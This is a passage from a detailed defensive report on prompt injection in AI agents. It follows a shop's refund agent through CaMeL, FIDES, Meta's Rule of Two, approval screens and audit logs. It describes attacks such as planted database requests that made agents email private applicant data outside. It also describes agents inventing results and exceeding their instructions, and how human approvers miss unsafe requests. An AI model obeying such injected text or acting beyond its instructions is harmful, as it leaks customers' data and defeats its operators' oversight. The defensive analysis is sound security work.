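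ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend ATLAS for threat modelling, but say that it focuses on LLM vulnerabilities and may miss some attacks that only work on agents. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) instead criticises ATLAS for not specifying the model versions or the attack procedures. The paper aims to calculate which attacks a particular set of agents is open to.

Their answer was an attack graph, a diagram in which each successful step makes further steps possible. The researchers extended MulVAL, an existing program that generates such graphs from facts and rules. A simplified rule for the refund agent might read:

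```prolog
exposed(Agent, Tool) :-
    reads(Agent, Source),
    outsiderCanWrite(Source),
    hasWriteTool(Agent, Tool),
    missingCheck(Tool).
```

The first line is true if all the conditions below it are true. The refund agent reads the mailbox, outsiders can write to the mailbox, the agent has `send_mail`, and nothing checks the recipient, so the program derives that `send_mail` is exposed. If the shop adds a check on the recipient, the last condition fails and the program no longer derives this. Surbatovich and colleagues traced IFTTT recipes in much the same way, using the related language Prolog. An IFTTT rule specifies where its data will go, but a rule about an agent can only describe where data might go if the model follows an outsider's instructions.

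Gandhi and colleagues tested ATAG by using it to graph an attack on a trip planner with three agents and another on a system that answers email. In the trip planner, the first agent didn't check its input, which let an attacker put a false destination in the itinerary that the last agent wrote. In the email system, a message from outside caused the reply-writing agent to search the mailbox and send back private details.

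However, the researchers wrote the rules to represent the attacks they demonstrated, so the test did not show whether ATAG can find unknown attacks as well as describe known ones. They left larger systems for future work.

The risk scores need similar caution. ATAG multiplies an agent's chance of compromise by its number of connections to other agents, as a proxy for possible damage. The refund agent works alone, so it would score zero however much money it could pay out. The chances come from a database of 44 records covering 37 model versions, based on three papers and the researchers' own attacks. A figure for one model version may be badly wrong for the next. A shop could ignore the scores and still use the graph to see which check would block the most attack routes.

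### The agencies' five risk categories

The guidance of May 2026 groups the risks of agents into five categories:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs or when an attacker takes over its identity. The procurement agent whose rights spread through a company was the agencies' example.
- Design and configuration risks arise from choices made before the agent runs, such as checking permissions only at start-up.
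- Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in a way that nobody intended, or when an attacker manipulates it.
- Structural risks arise from the connections between agents, tools and outside systems.
- Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out why the system did something or who is responsible for it.

The structural category has no close equivalent in STRIDE. In the agencies' scenario, a small fault causes several agents to replan repeatedly and hand each other unclear tasks. The extra traffic strains the system until some parts fail. Agents then invent the missing results, which other agents accept as true. One agent selects a malicious or badly configured tool, whose instructions spread to the others. No single component causes the whole failure, so a team that examined each component separately could approve them all.

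Accountability failures are close to repudiation in STRIDE, but they can happen without anyone lying about what they did. An agent can respond differently to the same prompt on another day, and its logs may be too long and repetitive to be much use. If three agents had each handled part of Dana's refund, the shop might know the amount was wrong but not which agent got it wrong. For the single refund agent, the shop would mainly need a log linking each tool call to the email and order record the model had read.

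A manager can assign each category to a team, but the categories are too broad to show a developer which flow to restrict. The diagram and the tool list are more useful for that.

### Do agents need a separate threat model?

ASD's ACSC and its partners want companies to handle agent security within their existing cyber security work. Agents use ordinary software, hardware and networks, and face many of the same attacks as other systems. A company that already manages identities, limits permissions, monitors its systems and plans for incidents can extend that work to agents. A separate AI security team might not know about a stolen token, and the cyber security team might not know which agent was using it.

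The incidents so far support this view. All the thefts with confirmed victims described earlier involved stolen tokens or a counterfeit package, both of which an ordinary threat model would include. Thieves were stealing access tokens long before agents used them, although Sotiropoulos's 2026 slides, hosted by NIST, list the exploitation of identity and access control among the novel risks of agents.

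The case for separate methods is that existing ones may not lead a team to ask the right questions. A conventional scanner can report that a program runs commands, but Leath and Huang point out that it won't report that a model chose them after reading a stranger's text. According to Help Net Security, two widely used governance frameworks, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the international standard ISO 42001, don't specify technical controls such as checking the arguments of a tool call. A company could have the committees and documents these frameworks call for and still let an agent use `send_mail` to email anyone.

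The two sides disagree less than this suggests. The agencies also consider the traditional analysis of separate components insufficient for agents, so they recommend STPA. Bishop Fox expects companies to use both STRIDE and MAESTRO, and advises them to treat an agent as a potential insider threat, like an employee who might misuse legitimate access.

One threat model would be better than two for the refund shop, because the agent and the old pipeline share a payment provider and a customer database. The shop could keep its STRIDE table, add the four flows from the agent's tool list, ask the STPA questions about each write tool, and then use OWASP's list to check for threats it had missed. MAESTRO and attack graphs would probably be worth the effort only if the shop had several agents that passed work to one another.

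This is a judgement about convenience, because there is little evidence about which approach prevents more incidents. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab, told Help Net Security that no large long-term studies yet compare incident rates between organisations that use technically specific frameworks and those that rely on broader governance, and he considers the field too new for a controlled comparison. He had a commercial reason to claim stronger evidence if it existed, because he co-founded Virtue AI, which published a case study on applying AI security controls at a financial firm. He does expect specific controls to work better. His analogy is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login and reduced break-ins when general policy commitments had not.

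## Which designs limit what a misled agent can do?

Training and filters lower the chance that an email misleads a model, but neither eliminates it. A cautious developer therefore assumes that the model will sometimes follow a stranger's instructions, and asks what the surrounding software can still guarantee. For the refund agent, one useful guarantee would be that no email, whatever it says, can make the agent send one customer's orders to another.

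Narrow permissions partly limit what a misled agent can do. But OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential gets an agent into a system without establishing which actions it may take there. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*: once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can meet this standard, so their designs deliberately give up some of the agent's capabilities.

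### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) provides a quick test based on three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent may have at most two of these three properties in one session, meaning a run that starts with an empty context. An agent that needs all three shouldn't act without supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta took the idea partly from Willison's lethal trifecta, but property C is broader than his third condition because it includes changing records and moving money, so the rule also covers a fraudulent refund.

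The refund agent has all three properties, so the shop would have to remove one. Without A, the agent could read mail only from senders the shop already trusts. Meta suggests limiting a personal email assistant to mail from close friends, but a shop has to read mail from any customer. Without B, the agent couldn't look up an order or reach the payment account. The shop would therefore have to remove C. Meta accepts an email tool that can write only to trusted recipients as a way to meet the rule, so the shop could replace `send_mail` and `issue_refund` with much more limited versions instead of removing them.

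The test's result depends on what the shop counts as sensitive. If a reviewer takes B to mean only customer data, an agent with just `read_mail` and `issue_refund` might seem to have only A and C, yet it could give away the shop's money. Text can also carry over from one session to the next. If one run saves a customer's words in an order record and a later run reads them, the later run has property A even if it never opens the mailbox.

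Meta warns that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excess privileges, and that a design can meet it and still fail if a user approves a warning without thinking. It also acknowledges that some background processes fit the rule badly because human approval would be disruptive or ineffective. A refund agent that a webhook starts at 3 a.m. is one example.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

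Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns and apply them to ten kinds of agent. The simplest is the action selector, in which the model matches a request to one of a few predefined actions and never receives what the action returns. In one example, a furniture shop's chatbot can fetch a link to the customer's last order or direct them to the password settings. Text hidden in an order record can't mislead the model, which never receives the record.

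The customer's own message still determines which action runs, so each action has to be safe for that customer to trigger. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest making customers log in before the chatbot files a return, because otherwise one customer might file a return for another's sofa. The main drawback is that the chatbot will wrongly turn away reasonable requests that the developer didn't foresee.

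In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss, the plan would be to read the calendar and then email the boss at a stated address. A malicious calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can change the body of the email.

Fixing an agent's plan in advance doesn't always prevent harm, and it makes the agent less flexible. An agent whose plan allows only finding and moving files could still move a confidential file to a public drive if a stranger's text determines which file it picks. An agent that plans its database queries in advance can't add another after seeing the first result.

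The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, divides an agent's work between two models. A privileged model plans the work and calls the tools but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. It can return a value too restricted to hold instructions, such as a number, or save its answer under a name like `$VAR`. The privileged model can pass `$VAR` to a tool without seeing the contents, which ordinary software fills in when the tool runs.

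A related pattern gives each document its own reading model. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker could get a malicious file classified as an invoice, but could also have done that by submitting a real invoice. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make the same argument about product reviews. A good way to judge a design is to check that a successful injection would gain the attacker no more than an ordinary lie would.

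The remaining two patterns from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues are deleting the user's message before the model writes its answer, and having the model write its whole plan as a computer program. The researchers expect most systems to need a combination of patterns.

### How CaMeL carries out one request

Google DeepMind's CaMeL ("CApabilities for MachinE Learning") is the best-known system of that last kind. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It fixes a flaw in the dual LLM pattern that Willison himself had not known about, according to his article on the paper, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

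Suppose Priya tells her assistant: "Email the August price list to Mei at our distributor. Her address is in the notes from Monday's meeting." People outside the company can edit those notes. Under the dual LLM pattern, the privileged model never sees the notes, but the quarantined model has to read them to find Mei's address. Text in the notes could make the quarantined model return an attacker's address instead of Mei's. The privileged model would then pass on that address without seeing it, and the price list would go to the attacker even though every step of the plan was correct.

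CaMeL handles the request in four stages.

1. **Planning.** The privileged model sees Priya's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a program in a restricted version of Python:

```python
notes = read_file("monday-notes")
address = reading_model("Find Mei's email address", notes, EmailAddress)
prices = read_file("august-prices")
send_mail(to=address, body=prices)
```

2. **Reading.** An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. At the second line it calls the quarantined model, which has no tools and must return an email address.

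3. **Labelling.** The interpreter attaches labels to every value. According to Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, these record the value's sources and its permitted readers. A value that the program derives from another inherits its label, so `address` carries the label of the meeting notes.

4. **Checking.** Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that receives the tool's name, the arguments and their labels, and either allows or denies the call. A policy for `send_mail` could require that the recipient's address comes from a trusted source and that the recipient is a permitted reader of the body.

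The address in this example comes from a file that outsiders can edit, so the interpreter doesn't send the email automatically and can prompt Priya to confirm the address. If she had typed the address herself, it would have passed the first part of the policy.

CaMeL also deals with the earlier case where Priya asked for a summary of the morning's mail and an outsider's message led her assistant to send out a price list. Its program for a summary has no step that sends anything, and no email can add one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted text may affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't create a new one, even if nobody has written any policies.

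The summary itself could still be false, because the outsider's message can mislead the quarantined model about what the mail contains.

### What CaMeL costs in lost tasks

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, the benchmark of tool-using agents in simulated applications. In the revised version of their paper, they report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees, about one-twelfth fewer than the 84% completed by an undefended system.

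The loss can be larger with other models. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and another defence, DRIFT, with five smaller models. Without an attack, task success ranged from 26% to 67%, depending on the combination of model and defence. Attack success rates were mostly below 3%. With no defence, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63.2% of the tasks, and a fixed set of attacks succeeded against it 50.4% of the time.

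CaMeL was also significantly slower than defences that only filter text or adjust the model's instructions when *ToolFence* (2026) ran them in the same test pipeline.

Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this burden and that prompt injection isn't fully solved. Willison likes CaMeL because it doesn't rely on more AI to catch attacks, but he is nervous about any design that requires users to think about security policies. He writes that after two decades in application security, he still hasn't fully figured out Amazon's permission system. If the policies are too strict, users will face constant requests for approval and may start accepting all of them.

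### FIDES lets the model see trusted data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which also attaches labels to data but keeps the ordinary agent loop. The model chooses each call after it receives the previous result, with the untrusted parts hidden. For example, if the model fetches an email, it might get the date but only a variable name in place of the body. It can then pass the variable to another tool or query a quarantined model about it.

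The model can also ask to open the variable. Its contents then enter the context, and FIDES marks everything the model decides afterwards as untrusted. Two main policies use these labels:

- The agent may take a consequential action only if the decision to take it, and in the strictest version every argument, came from trusted data.
- The agent may send information only to people who are allowed to read it.

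When the agent combines two documents, FIDES works out the new readers by taking those the documents have in common. If Priya, Sam and Lee may read a price list, and Sam, Lee and Mei may read a delivery plan, then a message that draws on both may go only to

{Priya, Sam, Lee} ∩ {Sam, Lee, Mei} = {Sam, Lee}

For the possible authors of the combined text, it takes everyone who could have written either document.

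FIDES can also label a value by how much information it can carry. A yes or no answer carries one bit, which is far too little to hold an instruction to email someone a price list. A policy may therefore let the agent act on a yes or no answer about an untrusted email but reject free text from the same email. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. A quarantined model first answers whether there is a request, then puts the details into fixed fields.

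Costa and colleagues ran AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with GPT-4o. The last column below shows the average of their results across the benchmark's four environments, weighted equally.

| Design | Successful injections | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent, with policy checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 61% |
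| FIDES, with policy checks | 0 | 50% |

Without the policy checks, the model could still open a hidden email and follow its instructions, so hiding untrusted text was not enough. The checks alone stopped every injection but halved the number of tasks the ordinary agent completed. FIDES recovered some of that loss, and its lead in task completion over the ordinary agent with checks grew from about 8 percentage points to 16 with o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

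The two zeros come from the researchers' own review. AgentDojo's automatic scoring had counted 20 successes against the ordinary agent with checks and three against FIDES with checks. Costa and colleagues excluded these because, for example, a policy had blocked the call or the attack had changed only the wording of a permitted message. A company might consider some of those altered messages harmful.

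The test also favoured FIDES because the researchers labelled a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. No company has a list of the fields that attackers will use in its own systems, and wrongly labelling a field as trusted would leave a gap in the protection.

The difference between CaMeL's seven-point loss and the 34-point loss here doesn't show that CaMeL is the better system, because the models, labels and policies differed. The loss also depends heavily on the kind of work. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the agent has to see the data before it can decide what to do. It does in 5% of office tasks, 10% of travel tasks, 43% of Slack tasks and 44% of banking tasks. Many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies forbid.

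### Agents that hand work to each other

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when one protected agent calls another. They built a system of three agents, all running CaMeL with GPT-5.2. One coordinated the work, another could query a database, and the third could send emails and Slack messages. A user asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. The researchers had planted a request in the database to email the same data to an outside address.

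The database agent and the coordinator treated the planted request as data, so neither changed its program. But the coordinator put the summary into its written request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions, so its planning model wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and also emailed the applicants' details to the outside address.

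The researchers call this boundary laundering. In their fix, multi-CaMeL, an agent sends its instructions and any untrusted values to the next agent separately, and the values keep their labels. On a benchmark of multi-agent systems, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL individually, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. An attacker who knows about the gap left by individual protection could still target it, as the researchers did. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks than the unprotected system, but only modestly fewer with the strongest of the five models they tried.

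Nikolaou and colleagues address a different limit. CaMeL checks a call only when the program reaches it, so a plan may run for many steps before a policy stops it. Some rules also concern the whole run. For example, a shop might require that every refund is eventually followed by a reply to the customer:

AG(issue_refund ⇒ AF send_mail)

AG means "at every point on every possible path", and AF means "at some later point on every path". A policy that checks one call at a time can't enforce this rule, because the agent makes the refund before the reply exists.

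CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, turns the program into a diagram of all its possible paths and checks the rules before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, the checker returns that path as a counterexample, and the planning model can try to repair the program. CaMeLoT treats loops cautiously, so it may reject some safe plans. CaMeL must still check rules that depend on actual values, such as who may read a certain file, while the program runs.

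### The refund agent without an agent

CaMeL and FIDES suit Priya's assistant, because she makes a new request each time and the software can treat everything else as data. The refund agent is different, because Dana's email is both the request and the untrusted data. The only trusted request is the shop's standing instruction. If CaMeL planned from that instruction, it would write much the same program for every email. The shop's developer might as well write the program once and have a colleague review it:

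```python
def handle(message):
    claim = reading_model(message.text, schema=Claim)   # has no tools
    if claim.kind != "damaged":
        return pass_to_staff(message)
    if not re.fullmatch(r"[0-9]{1,6}", claim.order_id):
        return pass_to_staff(message)

    order = query_orders(claim.order_id)
    if order is None or order.email != message.sender:
        return pass_to_staff(message)
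    if order.days_since_delivery > 30 or order.refunded:
        return pass_to_staff(message)

    issue_refund(order.id, order.amount_paid)           # to the original card
    send_mail(order.email, REFUND_TEMPLATE)
```

This is the LLM workflow from the earlier comparison of four ways to handle refunds, with stricter checks. Code confirms that Dana's order number contains only digits and that the order belongs to the address she wrote from. The refund goes to her original card, and the standard reply goes to the address on file. The function behind `issue_refund` also caps the total refunded on any order at the amount paid, so a duplicate webhook can't bring Dana's refund to £76.

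The model no longer chooses tools or writes their arguments directly. The four flows from the threat model still exist, but they can carry much less.

| Flow | In the agent | In the workflow |
|---|---|---|
| `read_mail` to `issue_refund` | Any order number or amount the model writes | The number of one of the sender's own orders |
| `read_mail` to `send_mail` | Any address and any text | Only whether the standard reply goes out |
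| `query_orders` to `issue_refund` | Any order or amount the model writes | The amount paid, which code copies |
| `query_orders` to `send_mail` | Any order record, to anyone | The address on file |

Dana has three orders, so an email from her address can only make the workflow refund one of the three or pass the message to staff. No email, however worded, can make the workflow send order records to anyone, because its code doesn't do that.

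This also blocks the main kinds of attack that Dingeto and Leeney found to work. In one of their scenarios, a note in a customer's sales record gave a false address for account summaries, and the agent emailed the summary there. Code that takes the recipient from the account owner's field would ignore the note. Other attacks kept the right recipient but changed the message, and a fixed template prevents that change.

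The check on the sender's address depends on the shop's email system to detect forgeries. Mail servers can authenticate a sender's address through a standard called DMARC, and the shop should forward any message that fails this test to its staff. A forger who got past the test could still only make the shop refund Dana's own card.

### What the workflow can't handle

The original agent could search for an order by name or write back to ask for a missing order number. The workflow passes these emails to the support staff, along with many other reasonable requests:

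- A customer bought the kettle while logged in under another email address.
- The card that paid for the order has expired, and the customer wants the money on a new one.
- The customer would like a replacement kettle and doesn't want a refund.

The gift-voucher return and the duplicate order mentioned earlier would also go to staff, although unusual cases like these originally made an agent attractive. The developer could add a branch for replacements, but each new branch takes work and needs its own checks.

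Emails with two requests cause more trouble, because the workflow may handle one and ignore the other. If Dana reports the cracked kettle and mentions that she has moved house, the reading model might return "damaged" and the correct order number. Dana would get her refund, but nobody would read about her new address. The shop could add a category for mixed requests, though the model would sometimes fail to recognize them.

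A shop can't predict from the AgentDojo results how many requests it would lose, because the losses depend so much on the tasks. It can measure them before launch by running last year's support emails through the workflow with refunds switched off. The restrictions do little harm if nine in ten refund requests pass, but if only half do, it may be worth using an agent for some of the rest, with a person approving its refunds.

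### Harms that remain

A customer whose kettle arrived intact can still claim that it was cracked. The reading model would report the claim accurately, the order would pass every check, and the shop would lose £38. If it makes 500 refunds of that size a month and one claim in 50 is false, it loses £380 a month. An employee who saw only the email would probably make the same mistake.

Prompt injection no longer adds much to this risk. An attacker who fully controls the reading model's answer can set it to "damaged" and an order number, but a false complaint would produce the same answer. The attacker can recover at most what they paid for recent orders. Automation makes false claims easier to repeat, so the shop should limit refunds per customer and refer frequent claimants to its staff.

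The reading model can also misread a genuine message. A customer might write that an earlier kettle arrived cracked but the one from order 4471 is fine. If the model returned "damaged" and 4471, the shop would refund a working kettle. The checks would pass because the order number is real and belongs to the sender.

The redesign also doesn't protect the shop's access tokens. Anyone who stole them could skip the workflow and call the database or the payment provider directly.

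Emails that fail the checks still reach the support staff, and some will contain text that an attacker wrote, which can deceive employees too. If the shop gave the staff an assistant with the original four tools to help clear the queue, the attacker's text would reach an agent, much as the planted request reached the messaging agent.

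## When should a person approve an action, and how is a bad one undone?

If the shop lets an agent handle refund requests that the workflow can't, an employee should approve some of the agent's actions. Approving every tool call could take nearly as long as doing the work by hand, so the shop has to choose which calls need approval.

### Sorting the refund agent's actions

*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts agents' actions into four kinds. Some change nothing outside the agent, and some can be reversed exactly. Others can't be reversed but can be remedied, for example by sending a correction after a mistaken email. The rest have no remedy, or only an impractical one.

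*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for undoing an action exactly. When the agent overwrites Dana's delivery address, the shop can undo the change if it saved the old address, if it can restore that address without anyone else's help, and if no outsider has seen or acted on the new one. The third condition is not met if a courier has already collected a parcel, or once an email to a customer has been delivered. A completed refund does not meet the second, because the shop needs the customer to pay the money back.

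The shop could sort its agent's actions as follows, with £50 as an arbitrary dividing line.

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Cost of an error | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an order | Nothing to undo | None while the data stays inside the agent | None |
| Draft a reply | Yes, by deleting it | A few minutes | None until someone sends it |
| Send the standard reply to the address on file | No, only correct it | An apology | A sample afterwards |
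| Send free text, or write to a new address | No | Another customer's data, or a false promise | Approval beforehand |
| Refund up to £50 after passing the coded checks | Only if the customer pays it back | Up to £50 | A sample afterwards |
| Refund more, or after failing a check | Only if the customer pays it back | Possibly hundreds of pounds | Approval beforehand |

Reading data becomes risky once the agent can also send data out. The software that Waghmare and Sufi tested therefore records whether a session has read any data. If so, the software puts any later call that could send data out in the highest risk class, unless every destination is on an approved list.

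ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies advise that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Otherwise an email that misled the model about a refund could also mislead it about whether to ask for approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI set such rules for Operator, its web-browsing agent. The user must confirm actions with real-world consequences and watch the agent on sensitive sites such as email. Operator declines some high-risk tasks.

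### What the approver needs to see

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. A supplier's note misleads the agent into copying the full invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right, so the approver can't tell that the request breaks the user's rule without knowing how the agent made the file.

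The researchers gave 80 volunteers one of four approval screens. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original rule and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
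| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further gain from stating the combined effect is uncertain because only 20 people used each screen. Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of the requests they saw were unsafe, and an employee who sees only one unsafe request a month may be less alert.

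For an unusual refund, Priya's screen could show this:

```text
Refund:       £212.00 to the card that paid for order 5102
Reply to:     sam@example.com (the address on the order)
Rule:         damaged goods, reported within 30 days of delivery
Order record: delivered 41 days ago
Prompted by:  email m-377, "The lamp arrived with a broken base..."
```

Priya can see that the complaint came 11 days late. The software should fill in these lines from the actual tool call and the shop's records, because a misled agent may write a misleading summary. Her approval should cover only this call's arguments, so that changing the amount requires a new approval.

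Priya can see whose words led to the request if the screen shows her the email, but those words could deceive her too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated approver that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tools' results. This keeps out hostile text, but it also prevents the approver from checking whether the agent found a job number in a query result or invented it. Priya needs to know which happened, so the screen should show the email and clearly mark it as the customer's words.

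### How carefully do people review?

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had earlier reported 93%. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests are probably safe. But in a controlled test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

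The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to care. Anthropic also published the study to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But an independent study had a similar result. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 34 people without software backgrounds decide whether to allow each action of a simulated assistant. They allowed 40% of the actions that went beyond the task they had set, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The figure is still about a third after excluding a harmless call to the airport that nearly everyone allowed.

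Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for actions such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which postponed most of their decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about.

Some users stop reviewing actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents working with files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files.

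The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in factories and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display where little happened. Making operators keep a written log didn't guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also warned that operators lose skills they no longer use. An employee who only approves refunds may gradually forget how to investigate one.

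An approval prompt at least demands a response, but there may be too many of them. Suppose a larger shop's agent handles 250 refund emails a day and asks before both write calls, `issue_refund` and `send_mail`. At 30 seconds each, the approvals take

500 × 30 seconds = 15,000 seconds = 4 hours 10 minutes

This is more than half an employee's working day, and over eight times as long as Bainbridge's half hour. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that an agent that asks for approval 500 times a day can be less safe than one that asks five times, because routine requests use up the attention needed for a dangerous one. An attacker could exploit this by sending many harmless requests before a harmful one.

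Showing each refund and its reply on one screen would halve the time. If only one case in ten then needed approval, Priya would have 25 decisions a day and could finish in under 13 minutes. Claude Code's users also seem to consider whole plans more carefully than single commands, since they reject 39% of plans and 3% of permission prompts. But some of those rejections may reflect taste rather than concern about safety.

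Approval is worth its cost when

p × c × L > k

where p is the chance that a request is wrong, c is the chance that the reviewer catches the error, L is the loss it would cause, and k is the cost of one review. At £15 an hour, 30 seconds cost 12.5p. If one refund in 100 is wrong and Priya catches half the errors, approval pays for itself on refunds above £25. If she catches only 13.6% of them, the threshold rises to about £92. The formula works less well for leaked records, because the shop can't easily put a price on those.

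An automated check could cover the remaining calls, but it shouldn't be the only protection. In an earlier test, Anthropic's check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### What a log must record

Afterwards, an investigator needs to know what happened without having to trust the agent's own account. Running the agent again may not reproduce the mistake. For Dana's refund, the entry for one call could look like this:

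```json
{
  "trigger": "mail webhook, message m-208",
  "text_read": ["m-208", "order 4471 as returned at 10:02:11"],
  "model": "exact model version",
  "instructions": "refund-rules-14",
  "identity": "refund-agent",
  "call": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": {"order_id": "4471", "amount": 38.00},
  "approved_by": null,
  "result": "r-91",
  "trace_id": "7c1e0a94d25b4f3e8a6d90b1c47f2e58"
}
```

The shop also has to keep the exact text that `text_read` refers to, because someone may edit the order record later. If the wrong customer received a refund, the investigator could then check whether the order number came from the email, the database or neither. This is strong evidence about the cause, though it can't prove why the model made the call. The identity field shows which account made the call, and the model version and instructions show whether the mistake followed an update.

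*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, found that few systems can undo earlier decisions and even fewer can undo outside effects such as payments. Software can undo an outside effect only if it recorded the information needed to do so when the agent acted. For a refund this is the number r-91, and for a changed address it is the old address.

ASD's ACSC and its partners advise companies to keep agents from writing to the logs and to require a person's approval for any request to delete them. The logs will contain customers' emails and orders, so the shop should also restrict who can read them.

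### Following one call across several systems

If the agent asks the courier to redirect a parcel, the shop's log records the request and the courier's log records what happened next. The July 2026 version of MCP fixes the names of three fields that link such records: `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`. The fields come from web standards and are included in each request's metadata.

The `traceparent` field does most of the work. It contains a version number, a 32-digit identifier for the whole run, a 16-digit identifier for the step that made the call, and a short set of flags:

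```json
"_meta": {
  "traceparent": "00-7c1e0a94d25b4f3e8a6d90b1c47f2e58-3f9a1c0e5d7b2468-01"
}
```

The shop's software creates the long identifier when the agent starts. The courier's MCP server keeps it when calling the courier's own systems, but replaces the step identifier with one for its own step. An investigator with access to all the records can search for the long identifier and see the calls as a tree. Of the other two fields, one carries details for particular monitoring products and the other carries any labels the developer adds. These labels may reach other companies, so they shouldn't include Dana's address.

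According to the Model Context Protocol project's release candidate announcement, several tools already passed on such identifiers, and fixed names let different products recognise them. But the chain breaks at any system that drops the identifier, and the courier may not share its logs.

### Limits, delays, restore points and revocation

A spending limit caps losses in advance. The smaller shop makes about 17 refunds of £38 a day, or roughly £650 in total. If the code behind `issue_refund` stops at £1,000 a day, a misled agent can lose no more than that before someone has to review the requests. An attacker could still use up the limit and delay honest customers' refunds, so requests beyond the limit should go to staff.

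Delaying an irreversible action gives people time to cancel it. The shop could hold each email for ten minutes and each refund for an hour. Otherwise, an agent can finish a refund in seconds, before anyone could interrupt it. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often, and this kind of supervision requires time to react. A delay only helps if someone checks the queue, so the shop should hold unusual overnight requests until morning.

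Restoring a database to an earlier state can erase good work. Suppose the agent changes an address at ten and the shop notices at four. Restoring the morning's copy would also delete every order placed since that copy was made. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a whole file erased edits that someone had made after the agent. Merging the versions kept later edits if they were in different paragraphs from the agent's, and left overlapping edits for a person to settle. For a single address, the shop should save the old value and restore it only if nobody has changed the field since the agent did. It should also keep its backups where the agent's token can't delete them, as the Railway incident showed.

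Revoking the agent's token stops new calls once every system rejects the token. Emails or refunds already waiting in a queue may still go out, so the shop has to cancel them separately.

None of these measures can make a stranger forget a customer's order history, recover money that a fraudster has withdrawn, or bring back the kettle that Dana threw away because an email told her she didn't need to return it. *Task-State Governance* (2026) counts completed financial settlements among the actions that software can't reverse, and proposes clearly marking such effects on an undo screen. Otherwise, an "undo" button beside a sent refund might make Priya less careful about approving it.

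### Reversibility before efficiency

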